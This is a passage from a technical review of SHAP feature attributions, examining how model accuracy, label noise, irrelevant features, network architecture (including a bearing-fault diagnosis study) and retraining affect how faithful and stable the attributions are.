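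Zuo and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 genes were prognostic, meaning that the gene's activity alone predicted survival (p < 0.05). DeepSHAP's lists contained a median of 37.5 prognostic genes across the cancers and 96 in lower-grade glioma. In several well-predicted cancers, networks with a higher C-index had more prognostic genes in their lists, with correlations above 0.6.

In contrast, more accurate networks found fewer prognostic genes in a cohort that combined lower-grade glioma with glioblastoma, a much more aggressive brain tumour. Zuo and colleagues suggest that accurate prediction in this group depends on complex combinations of genes, which a test of one gene at a time would miss. Alternatively, any gene that distinguishes the two tumour types may predict survival on its own in the mixed cohort, and a more accurate network may rely less on those genes and more on ones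 that separate patients with the same tumour type. Under either explanation, the number of prognostic genes is a poor measure of how true the attributions are to the data in this cohort.

Stability predicted the number of prognostic genes even after the researchers adjusted for the C-index, and they propose stability as a practical sign of biological validity. The evidence for this is indirect, because genes that correlate with survival in a group of patients are likely to recur across networks trained on those patients and to pass a survival test on them, whatever the genes' biological role.

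### Truth to the model at different accuracies

A correct SHAP calculation should describe a bad model as well as it describes a good one. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino et al., 2026) tested logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on 32 datasets and grouped the models by F1 score. It scored KernelSHAP on faithfulness, which is how well the attributions match the changes in the prediction when features are perturbed. A perfect match scores 1.

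The attributions became less faithful as the models improved. Among cases that all three models classified correctly, average faithfulness fell from 0.57 for F1 scores of 0.50–0.55 to 0.28 for scores above 0.95. The attributions also became more sensitive to small changes in the input. Their average change rose from 1.05 to 1.40, on a scale where 0 means no change.

The fall in faithfulness probably comes from using too few samples for the number of features, a fault in the SHAP calculation that more samples would reduce. Pereira and colleagues gave KernelSHAP 200 samples per explanation for every dataset, although the datasets had between 4 and 1,776 features. With more than 200 features, KernelSHAP's regression had more unknowns than data points. Attributions tended to be spread more widely in the better models. By the study's entropy measure, the spread was equivalent to equal shares for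 about 15 features in the lowest F1 band and about 90 in the highest.

Attributions were about as faithful for wrong predictions as for right ones. In the lowest band, average faithfulness was 0.57 for cases that every model classified correctly and 0.53 for cases that every model got wrong. In several other bands, the wrong predictions had slightly more faithful attributions. This is to be expected, because SHAP never uses the true outcome.

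### Recovering known features

Simulations can test whether attributions are true to the data because the researcher decides which features affect the outcome. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) trained XGBoost on two synthetic datasets, each with six relevant features, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*. One dataset had 100 cases of the rarer class per feature and the other had 200. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each and checked how often the six features with the highest global importance were the six relevant ones.

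SHAP almost never recovered all six with 100 cases per feature, and rarely did with 200. Yet the models separated the classes almost perfectly. Their average test AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 1.0 on both datasets.

Two related methods, SAGE and Shapley effects, also use Shapley's rule. SAGE divides a model's predictive performance among the features, and Shapley effects divide the variance of its output. All three methods failed at 100 cases per feature. At 200, SHAP still failed, but the other two usually found all six relevant features. XGBoost had evidently learned enough by then to identify those features, so SHAP's second failure was probably due to how it summarised the model. Stability rose from 0.74 to 0.81 for SAGE and from 0.73 to 0.83 for Shapley effects, but fell from 0.73 to 0.69 for SHAP. The second dataset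 also had more balanced classes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having more data.

More data does not help every learning method equally. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) compares estimated effects with the true effect for each case at several sample sizes. It reports that random forests attributed spurious effects to irrelevant features and estimated the true effects poorly even with large samples.

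Ensembling can also improve importance estimates without more data. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) describes a simulation with 100 features, 25 of which mattered. At every training size, importance scores calculated from an ensemble of ten neural networks were more accurate than those calculated from the separate networks, and better distinguished relevant from irrelevant features. The simulation measured importance as the loss of performance after retraining without a feature, rather than with SHAP. Still, the comparison separates the effect of model quality from that of the amount of data, which the 25-dataset experiment could not do.

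A simulation can also measure how far a model is from the best possible predictor. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) does this for models that predict numerical outcomes from 200 or 1,000 training cases. It measures squared error beyond unavoidable noise as a share of the outcome's variance, so the best possible predictor scores 0. The paper compares three types of boosted trees and an elastic net with two tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that take the training cases as input and need no further training.

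The hardest outcomes depended only on products of features. The foundation models' average errors were 0.22 and 0.27, while those of the boosted trees ranged from 0.40 to 0.55. The researchers then ranked the features with SAGE, using conditional removal, and compared the top of each ranking with the features that carried predictive information. They measured the match with an F1 score calculated over features instead of cases. Both foundation models and two of the three boosted-tree methods scored about 0.92–0.96. The elastic net, a linear model that cannot represent products, scored 0.36, close to the 0.37 or so expected from choosing features at random.

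The better models thus identified nearly the same features despite a large difference in prediction error, while a model of the wrong form identified none. The comparison is approximate because the errors are averaged over simulations with 10 and 50 features, but the SAGE results cover only those with 10. It also uses SAGE rather than SHAP, and the XGBoost simulation showed that SAGE can succeed where SHAP fails.

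### Noisy labels and unfinished training

Wrong labels have a predictable effect if they occur at random. Suppose that a share $r$ of the training labels flip, whatever the features. Cases whose true probability of a positive outcome is $f^*$ then appear positive with probability

$$(1-r)f^* + r(1-f^*) = r + (1-2r)f^*.$$

If each label is flipped with probability $r$, a true probability $p$ becomes $r + (1-2r)p$. A model that learns these new probabilities exactly has attributions $1-2r$ times the true ones, because adding the constant $r$ to every prediction doesn't change the attributions. If 20% of the labels are wrong, every attribution is 60% of its correct size and the ranking is unchanged. This scaling applies to attributions for probabilities, but not for log-odds. It also fails if the errors depend on the features, for example if a lender mostly overlooks defaults among applicants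 with good savings.

Stopping training too early can also shrink attributions. Gradient descent usually starts a logistic regression with all its weights at zero, which makes every attribution zero too. It then repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces log loss fastest. On the earlier lending task, where the true default probability is $0.1 + 0.6x_1 + 0.2x_2$, a logistic regression with enough data and training reproduces the true probabilities exactly. The table shows the effect of stopping after one large step (of size 4, with each feature centred on its average) for an applicant with both features.

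| Training | Accuracy | Missed payment | Low savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, correct labels | 80% | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Complete, 20% of labels wrong | 80% | 0.180 | 0.060 |
| One step | 80% | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| One step, low savings coded as 2 instead of 1 | 60% | 0.072 | 0.097 |

After one training step, the attributions are in the right order but only about a quarter of the right size, much like those of Model A. Coding low savings as 2 reverses the order, because early steps favour features with larger numerical values. Complete training would remove this effect by giving savings a smaller weight. The attributions of a partly trained model can therefore depend on the units of its inputs.

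The accuracies in the table use correct test labels. If 20% of the test labels were also wrong, the model in the second row would appear only 68% accurate, even though it makes the same decisions as the best possible predictor.

Label noise that would leave the ranking of features intact in unlimited data can reverse it in a small sample. Suppose that a model predicts the default rate in its training data for each of the four groups of applicants, with five training applicants per group. For an applicant with both features, its SHAP values rank low savings above the missed payment whenever the group with only low savings had more defaults than the group with only a missed payment. The chance of this is about 5% with correct labels and 13% when each label has a 20% chance of being wrong.

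*Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) reports simulations that vary the noise in the outcome. A method succeeded on a case if its ten most important interactions (combinations of features with a joint effect) included all the true ones. In one setting with 1,000 cases, TreeSHAP's success rate fell from 14.6% to 1.1% as the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 5 to 0.5. In another setting, the success rate never reached 1%.

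Two other importance measures succeeded in more than 99.9% of the same simulations, even with the most noise. The forests had therefore learned the interactions, but TreeSHAP did not single them out. Finding interactions is harder than finding individual features, and these simulations don't show how often noise keeps SHAP from finding individual features.

### Irrelevant features

When data is limited, some irrelevant features match the outcome by chance, and the model uses them. A well-trained model would learn to ignore these features if it had unlimited data. Wallsberger and colleagues also tested logistic regression on synthetic datasets with 53 or 14 features, of which two to five were relevant. Neither SAGE nor Shapley effects consistently found the relevant features among 53, but both found them more often among 14. The test AUC was at least 0.97 in most of these experiments, so the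 failures were hard to detect from the AUC.

In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to detect influenza infection in 60 samples of lung cells. The network had one branch for proteins and another for metabolites, the small molecules that cells produce and use. The researchers added up to 4,000 random, irrelevant features to the 138 metabolites, trained ten networks at each noise level, and compared the SHAP rankings of the original features before and after the addition.

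In one version, the protein branch began with 128 units per layer. When the researchers kept the layer sizes fixed and added noise, the rankings moved further from the originals, but test performance stayed nearly perfect. When they instead enlarged the metabolite branch and shrank the protein branch, the rankings became much more stable, but test performance fell.

Claborne and colleagues suspect that a smaller network is less able to exploit chance patterns in the noise. Their other version, in which the protein branch began with 512 units per layer, fits this explanation less well. There, the fixed network had the more stable rankings, and they were also more stable than those of the smaller fixed network. The experiment shows that irrelevant features disturb SHAP rankings, but it can't show how often they hide the correct ranking, because the true ranking of the original features is unknown.

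*RoSHAP* (2026) tests this with known relevant and irrelevant features. A SHAP ranking from an XGBoost classifier trained on a single split of the data could miss important predictors, while a ranking based on many bootstrap runs captured them more reliably. One run's ranking may therefore leave out a relevant feature because of the particular cases the model was trained on.

The SHAP calculation can also partly hide a model's use of irrelevant features. In *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021), Campbell, Roder and colleagues trained random forests on 240 simulated cases with 200 informative and 200 uninformative features. When each informative feature differed between the classes by a quarter of a standard deviation, the forest was 80% accurate. If the features were independent, the best possible accuracy would be about 96%, so most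 of the errors would come from a weak model rather than a hard task. With larger differences, the forests reached 100% accuracy.

TreeSHAP gave attributions to features that the trees had not used for the case being explained. These attributions could be large for informative features and were smaller for uninformative ones. TreeSHAP also averages over branches that the case did not follow, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that an uninformative feature's effects tend to cancel out across those branches. The attributions may therefore reflect the data more faithfully than the forest's decision for that case does, which would make TreeSHAP less suitable for checking whether a model relied on noise for a particular person.

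Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that irrelevant features received a larger share of the total absolute attribution on predictions where the model was more uncertain. They added random features to four datasets, up to ten for every original feature, and retrained random forests and logistic regressions. They estimated uncertainty from the disagreement between the trees of a forest or between 20 logistic regressions trained on resampled data.

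However, this measure is a ratio, so a weak signal can lower it as much as strong noise can. If noise has attributions totalling 0.05 in two cases, and the original features total 0.30 in one and 0.05 in the other, the original features' share falls from 86% to 50% although the noise has the same effect. Uncertain cases often have predictions near the middle of the range, where the attributions of informative features may be small or cancel out.

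The same problem affects a second test, in which Mikriukov and colleagues replaced each case's most important features with typical values. Predictions changed more for cases with low uncertainty, which the researchers interpret as a sign that those attributions were more faithful. But a confident prediction is usually further from the average and has more room to change, so the difference could occur even if SHAP described the model equally well for low- and high-uncertainty cases.

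## Does the type of network change the attributions?

Two types of network can learn different functions from the same data and so get different SHAP attributions. But they usually differ in accuracy too, so it is hard to tell whether the attributions differ because of the architecture (how the network is built) or because one network has learned the task better. In a study of damaged ball bearings, for example, architecture at first seems to matter a great deal.

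### Explaining a vibration signal

*CS-SHAP* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP to explain networks that diagnose faults from vibration. A ball bearing has steel balls that roll between an inner and an outer ring, called races. If the outer race has a pit, every ball that passes over it knocks against the metal, and the machine briefly vibrates at a high frequency. This is the carrier frequency, and it depends on which parts of the machine the knock sets vibrating. The number of knocks per second is the modulation frequency. It depends on the bearing's dimensions and speed, so it indicates which part of the bearing is damaged.

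*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, a follow-up by four of the same authors (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025), gives the figures for this bearing. The shaft turns 30 times a second, and the balls pass a given point on the outer race 107.55 times a second. An outer-race fault has two components, which ring at about 2.87 kHz (2,870 vibrations per second) and about 3.4 kHz, and both repeat 107.55 times a second. An inner-race fault rings at similar frequencies, 2.74 and 3.54 kHz, but repeats 162.45 times a second. An engineer therefore needs both the ringing frequency and the repetition rate (the modulation frequency) to recognise a fault, but the modulation frequency separates these two faults much more clearly.

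The networks receive the raw signal, which is a list of 2,000 measurements covering a sixth of a second. If SHAP treated each measurement as a feature, it would mostly show when the knocks occurred, which does little to identify the kind of fault. *CS-SHAP* converts the signal into a map with carrier frequency along one axis and modulation frequency along the other, and treats each cell of the map as a feature. The conversion measures how strong each carrier frequency is from moment to moment, then how fast that strength rises and falls. To remove a cell, SHAP replaces its value with the value from a background signal, converts the altered map back into a vibration signal and gives the result to the network.

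The map contains only strengths, so converting it back also requires the phases, which describe how the waves line up in time. SHAP treats the phases as additional features with their own attributions. The map of a prediction therefore doesn't show everything the network used.

### Three networks and one fault

The data come from a public collection of bearing recordings at Case Western Reserve University. They cover four classes (healthy, inner-race fault, ball fault and outer-race fault), with 119 samples each. The researchers used 70% of the samples for training and 30% for testing, or about 83 and 36 per class. They then compared three networks' SHAP attributions for one sample with an outer-race fault. One network was a ResNet, a deep CNN with shortcuts that let information skip layers.

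| Network | Probability of the correct fault | Attributions of the two components |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 69.0% | One near zero, the other faint |
| Transformer | 100% | One still weak, with slight attributions in empty regions of the map |
| ResNet | 100% | Both clear |

The researchers judge the attributions generally accurate for all the networks, and they suggest that the attention mechanism explains the Transformer's pattern. They do not conclude that CNNs have better attributions than Transformers, or Transformers better ones than MLPs, although the results could be read that way.

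A second experiment in the same study used only one type of network, a CNN, and added increasing amounts of noise to the signal. The CNN's probability for the correct class fell from 100% to 80.22% and then to 33.66%. The attributions necessarily faded too, because SHAP attributions sum to the prediction minus the base value.

*CS-SHAP* does not report the base value. The table uses an assumed value of 25%, the average output of a good classifier over a background with equal numbers of samples from four classes. This assumption is plausible because the SHEP paper used five background samples from each class.

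| Noise | Probability | Left to share among the features |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | about 75 percentage points |
| Middle | 80.22% | about 55 points |
| Highest | 33.66% | about 9 points |

If the true base value were 20%, each total would be 5 points higher. The drops between the rows would stay the same, as long as noise did not change the base value. At the highest noise level, the SHAP values add up to very little, and a faint map correctly reflects the network's reduced confidence.

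Attributions normally fade when a network loses its evidence, but the sum property alone does not guarantee that every attribution shrinks, because it limits only the total. A fault component could keep an attribution of 40 points at the highest noise level if other features had attributions totaling −31.

### Architecture or accuracy?

The noise experiment shows that attributions can fade without a change of architecture, so the MLP's map may be faint for the same reason. With a base value of 25%, the MLP's attributions summed to 44 points, against 75 for the other two networks. If this were the only difference, its map would look like the ResNet's at about three-fifths strength. But one component almost vanished from the MLP's map, so its attributions must also be distributed differently.

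One possible reason is that the two components are redundant. Every outer-race fault in the data has both, so a network can recognise the fault from either one, and training doesn't force it to use both. For example, one idealised network could detect the fault from component A alone, a second from either component, and a third only when both are present. All three would make the same correct prediction for every real sample, and each would have a base value of 25%.

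| What the network needs | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75 points | 0 |
| A or B | 37.5 points | 37.5 points |
| A and B | 37.5 points | 37.5 points |

The second network reaches 100% when it is given either component, and adding the other changes nothing. The third stays at 25% until it is given both. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the components can be added, so both networks get the same attributions. A map with one missing component can therefore be exactly faithful to the model, even if the model is perfectly accurate. A map with two clear components doesn't show whether the network could still recognise the fault if one were hidden, although it looks more like an engineer's description of the fault.

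The same reasoning may explain the Transformer's weak component. The Transformer and the ResNet both gave a probability of 100%, so if their base values were equal, their attributions had the same sum. This makes them a better comparison than the MLP and the ResNet. But type-specific shortcuts would need to appear repeatedly, and this comparison uses a single sample and one training run of each network. Another Transformer trained from a different random seed might rely more on the other component.

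The Transformer's attributions in empty regions are not necessarily mistakes either. The SHEP paper explains that the absence of one fault can be evidence for another. In a simulation with known components, a CNN with 99.98% test accuracy identified the second of two faults partly by the presence of its own component and partly by the absence of the first fault's component. SHAP gave positive attributions to both components' regions of the map, although the first fault's region was empty. Similarly, a network may diagnose an outer-race fault partly because nothing in the signal repeats 162.45 times a second. To judge the Transformer's map, a reader would have to check whether its faint attributions lie where the other faults would appear.

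Sampling noise could also produce faint attributions. The SHEP paper estimated SHAP values from only five random orders of the features, although its finest maps of this kind had 912 features even after it grouped neighbouring cells. The attributions in such an estimate always add up to the right total, but those of weakly influential features can vary from run to run. If *CS-SHAP* used a similarly small number of orders, repeating the calculation on the same Transformer would show which faint attributions persist.

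The explanation by attention is a conjecture. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) note that attention weights do not directly determine the output. The weights multiply values that the network computes separately, and further layers transform the result. A network could therefore spread its attention widely and still base its prediction on one component. Eggen and colleagues also cite a proof that attention weights cannot be Shapley values. Testing the conjecture would require changing only the attention layers and checking whether the SHAP map changes as predicted.

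The experiment also doesn't show that lower accuracy caused the MLP's faint map, because 69.0% is the MLP's confidence in one sample, not its accuracy. A network can classify every test sample correctly with 69% confidence, or be 100% confident in this one and wrong about many others. The comparison therefore confounds architecture, overall accuracy and confidence in the chosen sample.

A better experiment would train each type of network many times and explain the same samples with the same background data. It would also compare networks with similar log loss, for example by stopping a ResNet's training early, when its log loss is close to the MLP's. If the half-trained ResNet also lost one of the components, weak learning would be the more likely cause. If it consistently showed both components, but more weakly, while the MLPs kept losing one, the architecture would be the more likely cause.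 The CNN in the noise experiment is the closest to such a control, but noise changes the signal as well as the network's confidence.

Matching accuracy in this way also removes part of the architecture's effect on the attributions. A CNN's sliding filters can detect a knock wherever it occurs in the signal, whereas an MLP has separate weights for every moment and must learn each position from about 83 examples per class. The MLP's structure may therefore make it less accurate, and its lower accuracy may make its attributions fainter. A researcher who wants to know whether an MLP's attributions differ from those of an equally accurate CNN would have to exclude this effect, but it is relevant to an engineer choosing a network for this task.

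### Tests with known signals

Synthetic data provide a stronger test because the researcher decides where the information is. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 datasets in which most cases had 50 features measured at 50 time steps. In most datasets, they added a constant to a known block of these 2,500 values in one class and subtracted it from the same block in the other. A perfect explanation should highlight only that block.

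The study compared four networks. Two were forms of LSTM, which reads a series step by step and carries a memory forward. The others were a temporal convolutional network (TCN), a kind of CNN for long series, and a Transformer. The attribution methods included DeepSHAP; Shapley sampling, which averages over random orders of the features; and GradientSHAP, which estimates attributions from the slope of the network's output. All the reported results are for networks with more than 95% accuracy, so poor prediction can't explain most of the failures.

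The researchers measured the precision and recall of the highlighted values, counting the informative values as positives. Architecture affected both more than anything else, while the attribution methods did not differ clearly. For the ordinary LSTM, replacing the highlighted values reduced accuracy about as much as replacing randomly chosen ones. Across the networks, the methods tended to find the right moments but highlighted nearly every feature at those moments, informative or not.

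Another comparison suggests that labels such as "CNN" are too broad. When Ismail and colleagues gave the same data to an ordinary CNN as an image, its gradients distinguished the informative values from their neighbours. The TCN is also convolutional, but its gradients mainly distinguished informative moments. Its maps became easier to read when the researchers rearranged the 50 parallel series into one long series. This comparison used gradients rather than SHAP values, but it shows that the arrangement of the input can matter as much as the type of network.

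Training also affects attributions, so two networks with the same architecture can have attributions of different quality. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) used the same benchmark to test a method that trains a network to give the same output when inputs with small gradients are hidden. The method brought the attributions of the TCN and of one form of LSTM closer to the known signals. Transformers had the worst results of the networks tested, and the bearing study also ranked them below convolutional networks.

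The benchmark counts an attribution as wrong if it leaves out an informative value, even if the network didn't use that value. The three idealised bearing networks also illustrate this weakness. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) make the same objection in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* and consider precision and recall misleading measures of faithfulness. If the planted block contains 900 informative values and a Transformer needs only 100 of them, an attribution with a recall of 11% may be exactly true to the model. Requiring 95% accuracy doesn't remove this problem, because the informative values are redundant and networks can be accurate while using different ones.

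The low precision is harder to justify, because uninformative values cannot help a network predict new cases. A network might still respond to them, in which case the attributions would accurately describe a slightly faulty model. The benchmark cannot distinguish this from an error in the attribution method without directly checking how each network responds to the highlighted values.

### Tests that alter the input

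Other studies alter the inputs with the largest attributions and measure how far the prediction falls, which avoids assuming that the network uses all the informative values. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) did this for a CNN, a Transformer and a bidirectional LSTM. They used two public datasets and a synthetic one with known signals and adjustable difficulty.

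They replaced the chosen values with random noise, having put the same kind of noise into the training data so that the altered inputs would resemble those used in training. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) extended the comparison to 20 public datasets with the same three types of network. Four of its six attribution methods approximated SHAP.

Šimić and colleagues objected that the choice of replacement values can determine the result. In their early experiments, the predicted probability of a class sometimes fell from 1 to 0 after a minimal change, regardless of whether the altered values mattered, because the new input was unlike any in the training data. A test that alters only the highest-ranked values would then give the attributions an excellent score, since the prediction falls quickly.

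Some networks tolerate strange inputs better than others, which can distort comparisons between architectures. Suppose a CNN and a Transformer have equally faithful attributions, but the Transformer's prediction changes sharply after any alteration to the input. A test that alters only the highest-ranked values would give the Transformer a better score, even though its attributions are no more faithful. Altering the lowest-ranked values as well reveals the problem, because the Transformer's prediction changes sharply then too.

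Šimić and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the two tests and how consistently it had the right sign across cases. They used 12 attribution methods, 23 ways of altering the input, five types of network and five datasets. No method was best for every network and dataset, and faithfulness depended on the data as well as the architecture. These results do not support a fixed ranking of architectures. They also mean that a method that works well on one CNN has to be checked again when the data change, even if the new network is also a CNN.

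### Differences that come from the SHAP calculation

When each type of model has its own SHAP algorithm, the algorithms may cause some of the differences between the attributions. Lamens and Bajorath (2025) examined this in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods* by explaining each of their models twice.

Their models predicted whether a chemical compound acts on a particular protein. For each of ten proteins, they used between 1,305 and 3,858 active compounds and an equal number of randomly chosen compounds that they presumed inactive. The inputs were 2,048 yes-or-no features that record patterns of neighbouring atoms. For each protein, they trained a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer, and two support vector machines (SVMs), which classify a compound by its similarity to selected training examples. The two SVMs used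 different measures of similarity. All four kinds of model had a median accuracy close to 100% over ten trials per protein, so they were about equally accurate.

They explained every model with KernelSHAP and again with an algorithm designed for that kind of model. The table gives the correlations between the resulting attributions.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Random forest: KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP | 0.97 |
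| The two SVMs, both with KernelSHAP | 0.94 |
| Neural network and first SVM (Tanimoto similarity), both with KernelSHAP | 0.76 |
| Neural network and second SVM (radial basis function), both with KernelSHAP | 0.74 |
| Different models, each with its own specialised algorithm | Generally low or absent |

With KernelSHAP, the neural network and the SVMs appeared to use the features in fairly similar ways. With the specialised algorithms, most of this similarity disappeared, although the models were the same. KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP also gave considerably different attributions for the neural network. A researcher who had run only the specialised algorithms would probably have concluded that these equally accurate models worked in very different ways, but much of the apparent difference came from the algorithms.

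Some of the difference does seem to come from the models. Even when KernelSHAP was used for all four, the random forest's attributions did not closely match those of the other three, and the two algorithms used to explain the random forest agreed almost perfectly with each other. The high correlations in the table also combine the features a compound has with those it lacks. Within either group, most correlations were low. The models may therefore agree less than 0.76 or 0.94 suggests, especially for a chemist who wants to know which of the patterns present in a molecule matter.

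The specialised algorithms calculate exact Shapley values for the SVMs, but this may not settle which explanation is right, because Lamens and Bajorath report these values on a log-odds scale. If they applied KernelSHAP to probabilities, part of the disagreement arises because the methods attribute different outputs, and using more samples would not remove that part. Neither algorithm is exact for the neural network, so the comparison shows that at least one is inaccurate, but not which one.

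The algorithm also affected how concentrated the attributions looked. For active compounds, KernelSHAP needed fewer than 20% of the features to account for 90% of the neural network's total absolute attribution, while DeepSHAP needed more than 30%. A reader comparing the two results might think that the DeepSHAP result came from a network that uses more of the molecule. Similarly, a reader might infer from the bearing maps that the Transformer uses more of its input than the ResNet, because its attributions were more scattered.

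Other attribution methods can differ even more on a single type of network. *Signal or noise?* (2026) applied 12 methods to 90 CNNs that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the researchers altered the 30% of the input that each method ranked highest, the AUC (0.5 is no better than chance) fell to about 0.65 for DeepLiftSHAP, a version of DeepSHAP, but only to 0.92 for GradCAM, which uses the network's internal feature maps. A comparison of architectures that used one method for CNNs and another for Transformers could therefore find a large difference that came only from the methods.

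The SHEP paper used a CNN with 100% test accuracy on the bearing data to compare SHAP with a simpler method that masks one part of the map at a time. Masking showed which components of the signal supported the diagnosis but missed the evidence from absent ones. The methods also differ on the idealised networks. If either component is enough for a network, hiding one changes nothing, so masking gives both a score of zero. If the network requires both, hiding either one causes a 75-point drop. Masking therefore distinguishes two networks to which SHAP gives the same attributions, but SHAP gives credit to redundant components that masking scores at zero.

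The paper's own method, SHEP, averages the effect of adding a feature when nothing else is known and the effect of removing it when everything else is known, which are just two of the many comparisons in the Shapley formula. For most combinations of true and predicted class, its maps had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the SHAP maps, where 1 means an identical pattern. Grouping more cells together made the match closer and makes the calculation faster, but in the simulation it eventually merged the contributions of two components that were separate in finer maps. If two networks are explained at different resolutions, one could therefore appear to recognise a single component where the other recognises two.

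Lamens and Bajorath found that KernelSHAP and the specialised algorithms both identified informative features for every type of model, even where the algorithms disagreed about how much each feature contributed. They removed the lowest-ranked features step by step and retrained their models on the rest. The models predicted about equally well whether the ranking came from KernelSHAP or the specialised algorithm, and much better than after random removal. About 50 of the 2,048 features were enough for moderately good predictions.

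## How much do attributions change when a model is retrained?

The bearing study computed attributions for only one training run of each network, so it can't show how much retraining would change them. The change depends on the amount of data and on the feature's rank. The top-ranked features often keep their ranks, while those in the middle can move many places. Repeating the SHAP calculation also changes attributions, and on large datasets it can change them more than retraining does.

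### Three sources of variation

Retraining and repeated SHAP calculations involve three sources of variation. To measure one, a researcher changes it and holds the other two fixed.

| Source of variation | Changes between runs | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample | The training cases, through resampling or leaving some out | Random seed and SHAP settings |
| Random seed | The starting weights and the order of cases in training | Training cases and SHAP settings |
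| SHAP calculation | The background data and the sampled feature subsets | The trained model |

The effect of a new training sample on SHAP attributions is hard to isolate. Analysts usually draw the background data from the training data, so a new training sample also changes the background unless the researcher keeps it fixed. And if each network in a bootstrap experiment starts from new random weights, the experiment measures the combined effect of the training sample and the seed.

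If the sources of variation are independent, their variances add. Suppose an attribution has a standard deviation of 0.03 from training and 0.04 from the choice of background data. The total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$. Using ten times as much background data would cut the background part to about 0.013 and the total to about 0.033. More SHAP computation would not reduce the 0.03 from training.

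*Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) measures how stable attributions are across similar cases by comparing a case with realistic near neighbours. The trained model stays fixed, so the test doesn't show how much attributions would change with retraining.

### Early evidence from neural networks

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets, using different random seeds. They trained another 500 on each dataset, leaving a different training case out each time. They measured importance by the gradient (the slope of the network's output as a feature changes) rather than by SHAP. For each test case, they compared 24 networks in pairs and counted how many of the top five features each pair shared. As a baseline, they compared different cases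 within the same network.

| Dataset | New seed | One training case changed | Baseline: different cases, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Seizure | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| Warfarin dosing | 67% | 92% | 37% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% | 91% | 55% |
| Adult (income) | 83% | 89% | 46% |

Two networks trained on the German Credit dataset with different seeds shared an average of only 1.35 of their top five features. The sign of a feature's attribution also differed between some networks, so the feature counted towards a prediction in one and against the same prediction in another. Changing one training case replaced about half of the top five features.

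Attributions changed even when accuracy was high and stable. The leave-one-out Seizure networks averaged 97.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, but shared only a quarter of their top features. Attributions for the same case from two Seizure networks trained with different seeds agreed slightly less than one network's attributions for different cases.

Gradients probably overstate how much SHAP attributions change when a model is retrained. If two networks' outputs differ by a ripple of $0.01\sin(100x)$, their predictions never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by 1. SHAP averages differences in output instead of measuring a slope at one point. The earlier bound of $2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$ limits the resulting shift in a ten-feature model's SHAP attributions to 0.063 in total distance. If the networks' outputs differ substantially, the bound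 allows large changes in the attributions.

Black and colleagues report that combining networks into ensembles doubled the agreement between gradients on average, by their main measures. Agreement kept rising as they added networks, up to 20, the largest ensemble size they tried.

In *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) found even less agreement in image networks. They trained a network five times from different starting weights on MNIST (handwritten digits) and again on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They scored the importance of every pixel with gradients, LIME and DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP builds on. With all three methods, the scores from different runs were essentially uncorrelated.

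Averaging the scores over all the epochs (passes through the training data) of a single run raised the correlation between runs substantially for MNIST but only a little for CIFAR-10. The least stable pixels were those with low importance or with scores that closely tracked another pixel's. Low-importance pixels appear less stable partly because the measure of instability divides a score's standard deviation by its average. Scores for individual pixels are also especially likely to change between runs, because a network can usually use a neighbouring pixel instead without losing accuracy.

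In *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained 200 networks on bootstrap samples from each of several patient datasets. In GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients, an ordinary network's predicted risk of death differed from the bootstrapped networks' median prediction by 5.9 percentage points on average. This difference was almost as large as the average risk, since 7% of the patients died.

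Matijevic and Yau also trained a network with a penalty that pulled its predictions towards those of the bootstrapped networks, which cut the average difference to 1.9 points. The SHAP values of this network and the ordinary one had a correlation of 0.894, and the two networks separated survivors from non-survivors about equally well. Predicted risks can therefore change a lot while SHAP rankings stay mostly the same. This can happen if one network overstates everyone's risk by a similar amount, which mainly changes the base value. In contrast, Matijevic and Yau report that the bootstrapped networks used the predictors in different ways, which they see as a drawback of explaining an ensemble.

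### Training against the SHAP calculation

Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of retraining a model and repeating the SHAP calculation on the same datasets. One random seed controlled training, and another controlled the selection of background data. They varied one seed at a time over five runs and compared all ten pairs of runs for each test case. Each calculation used 100 background cases, the number used in SHAP's official tutorials.

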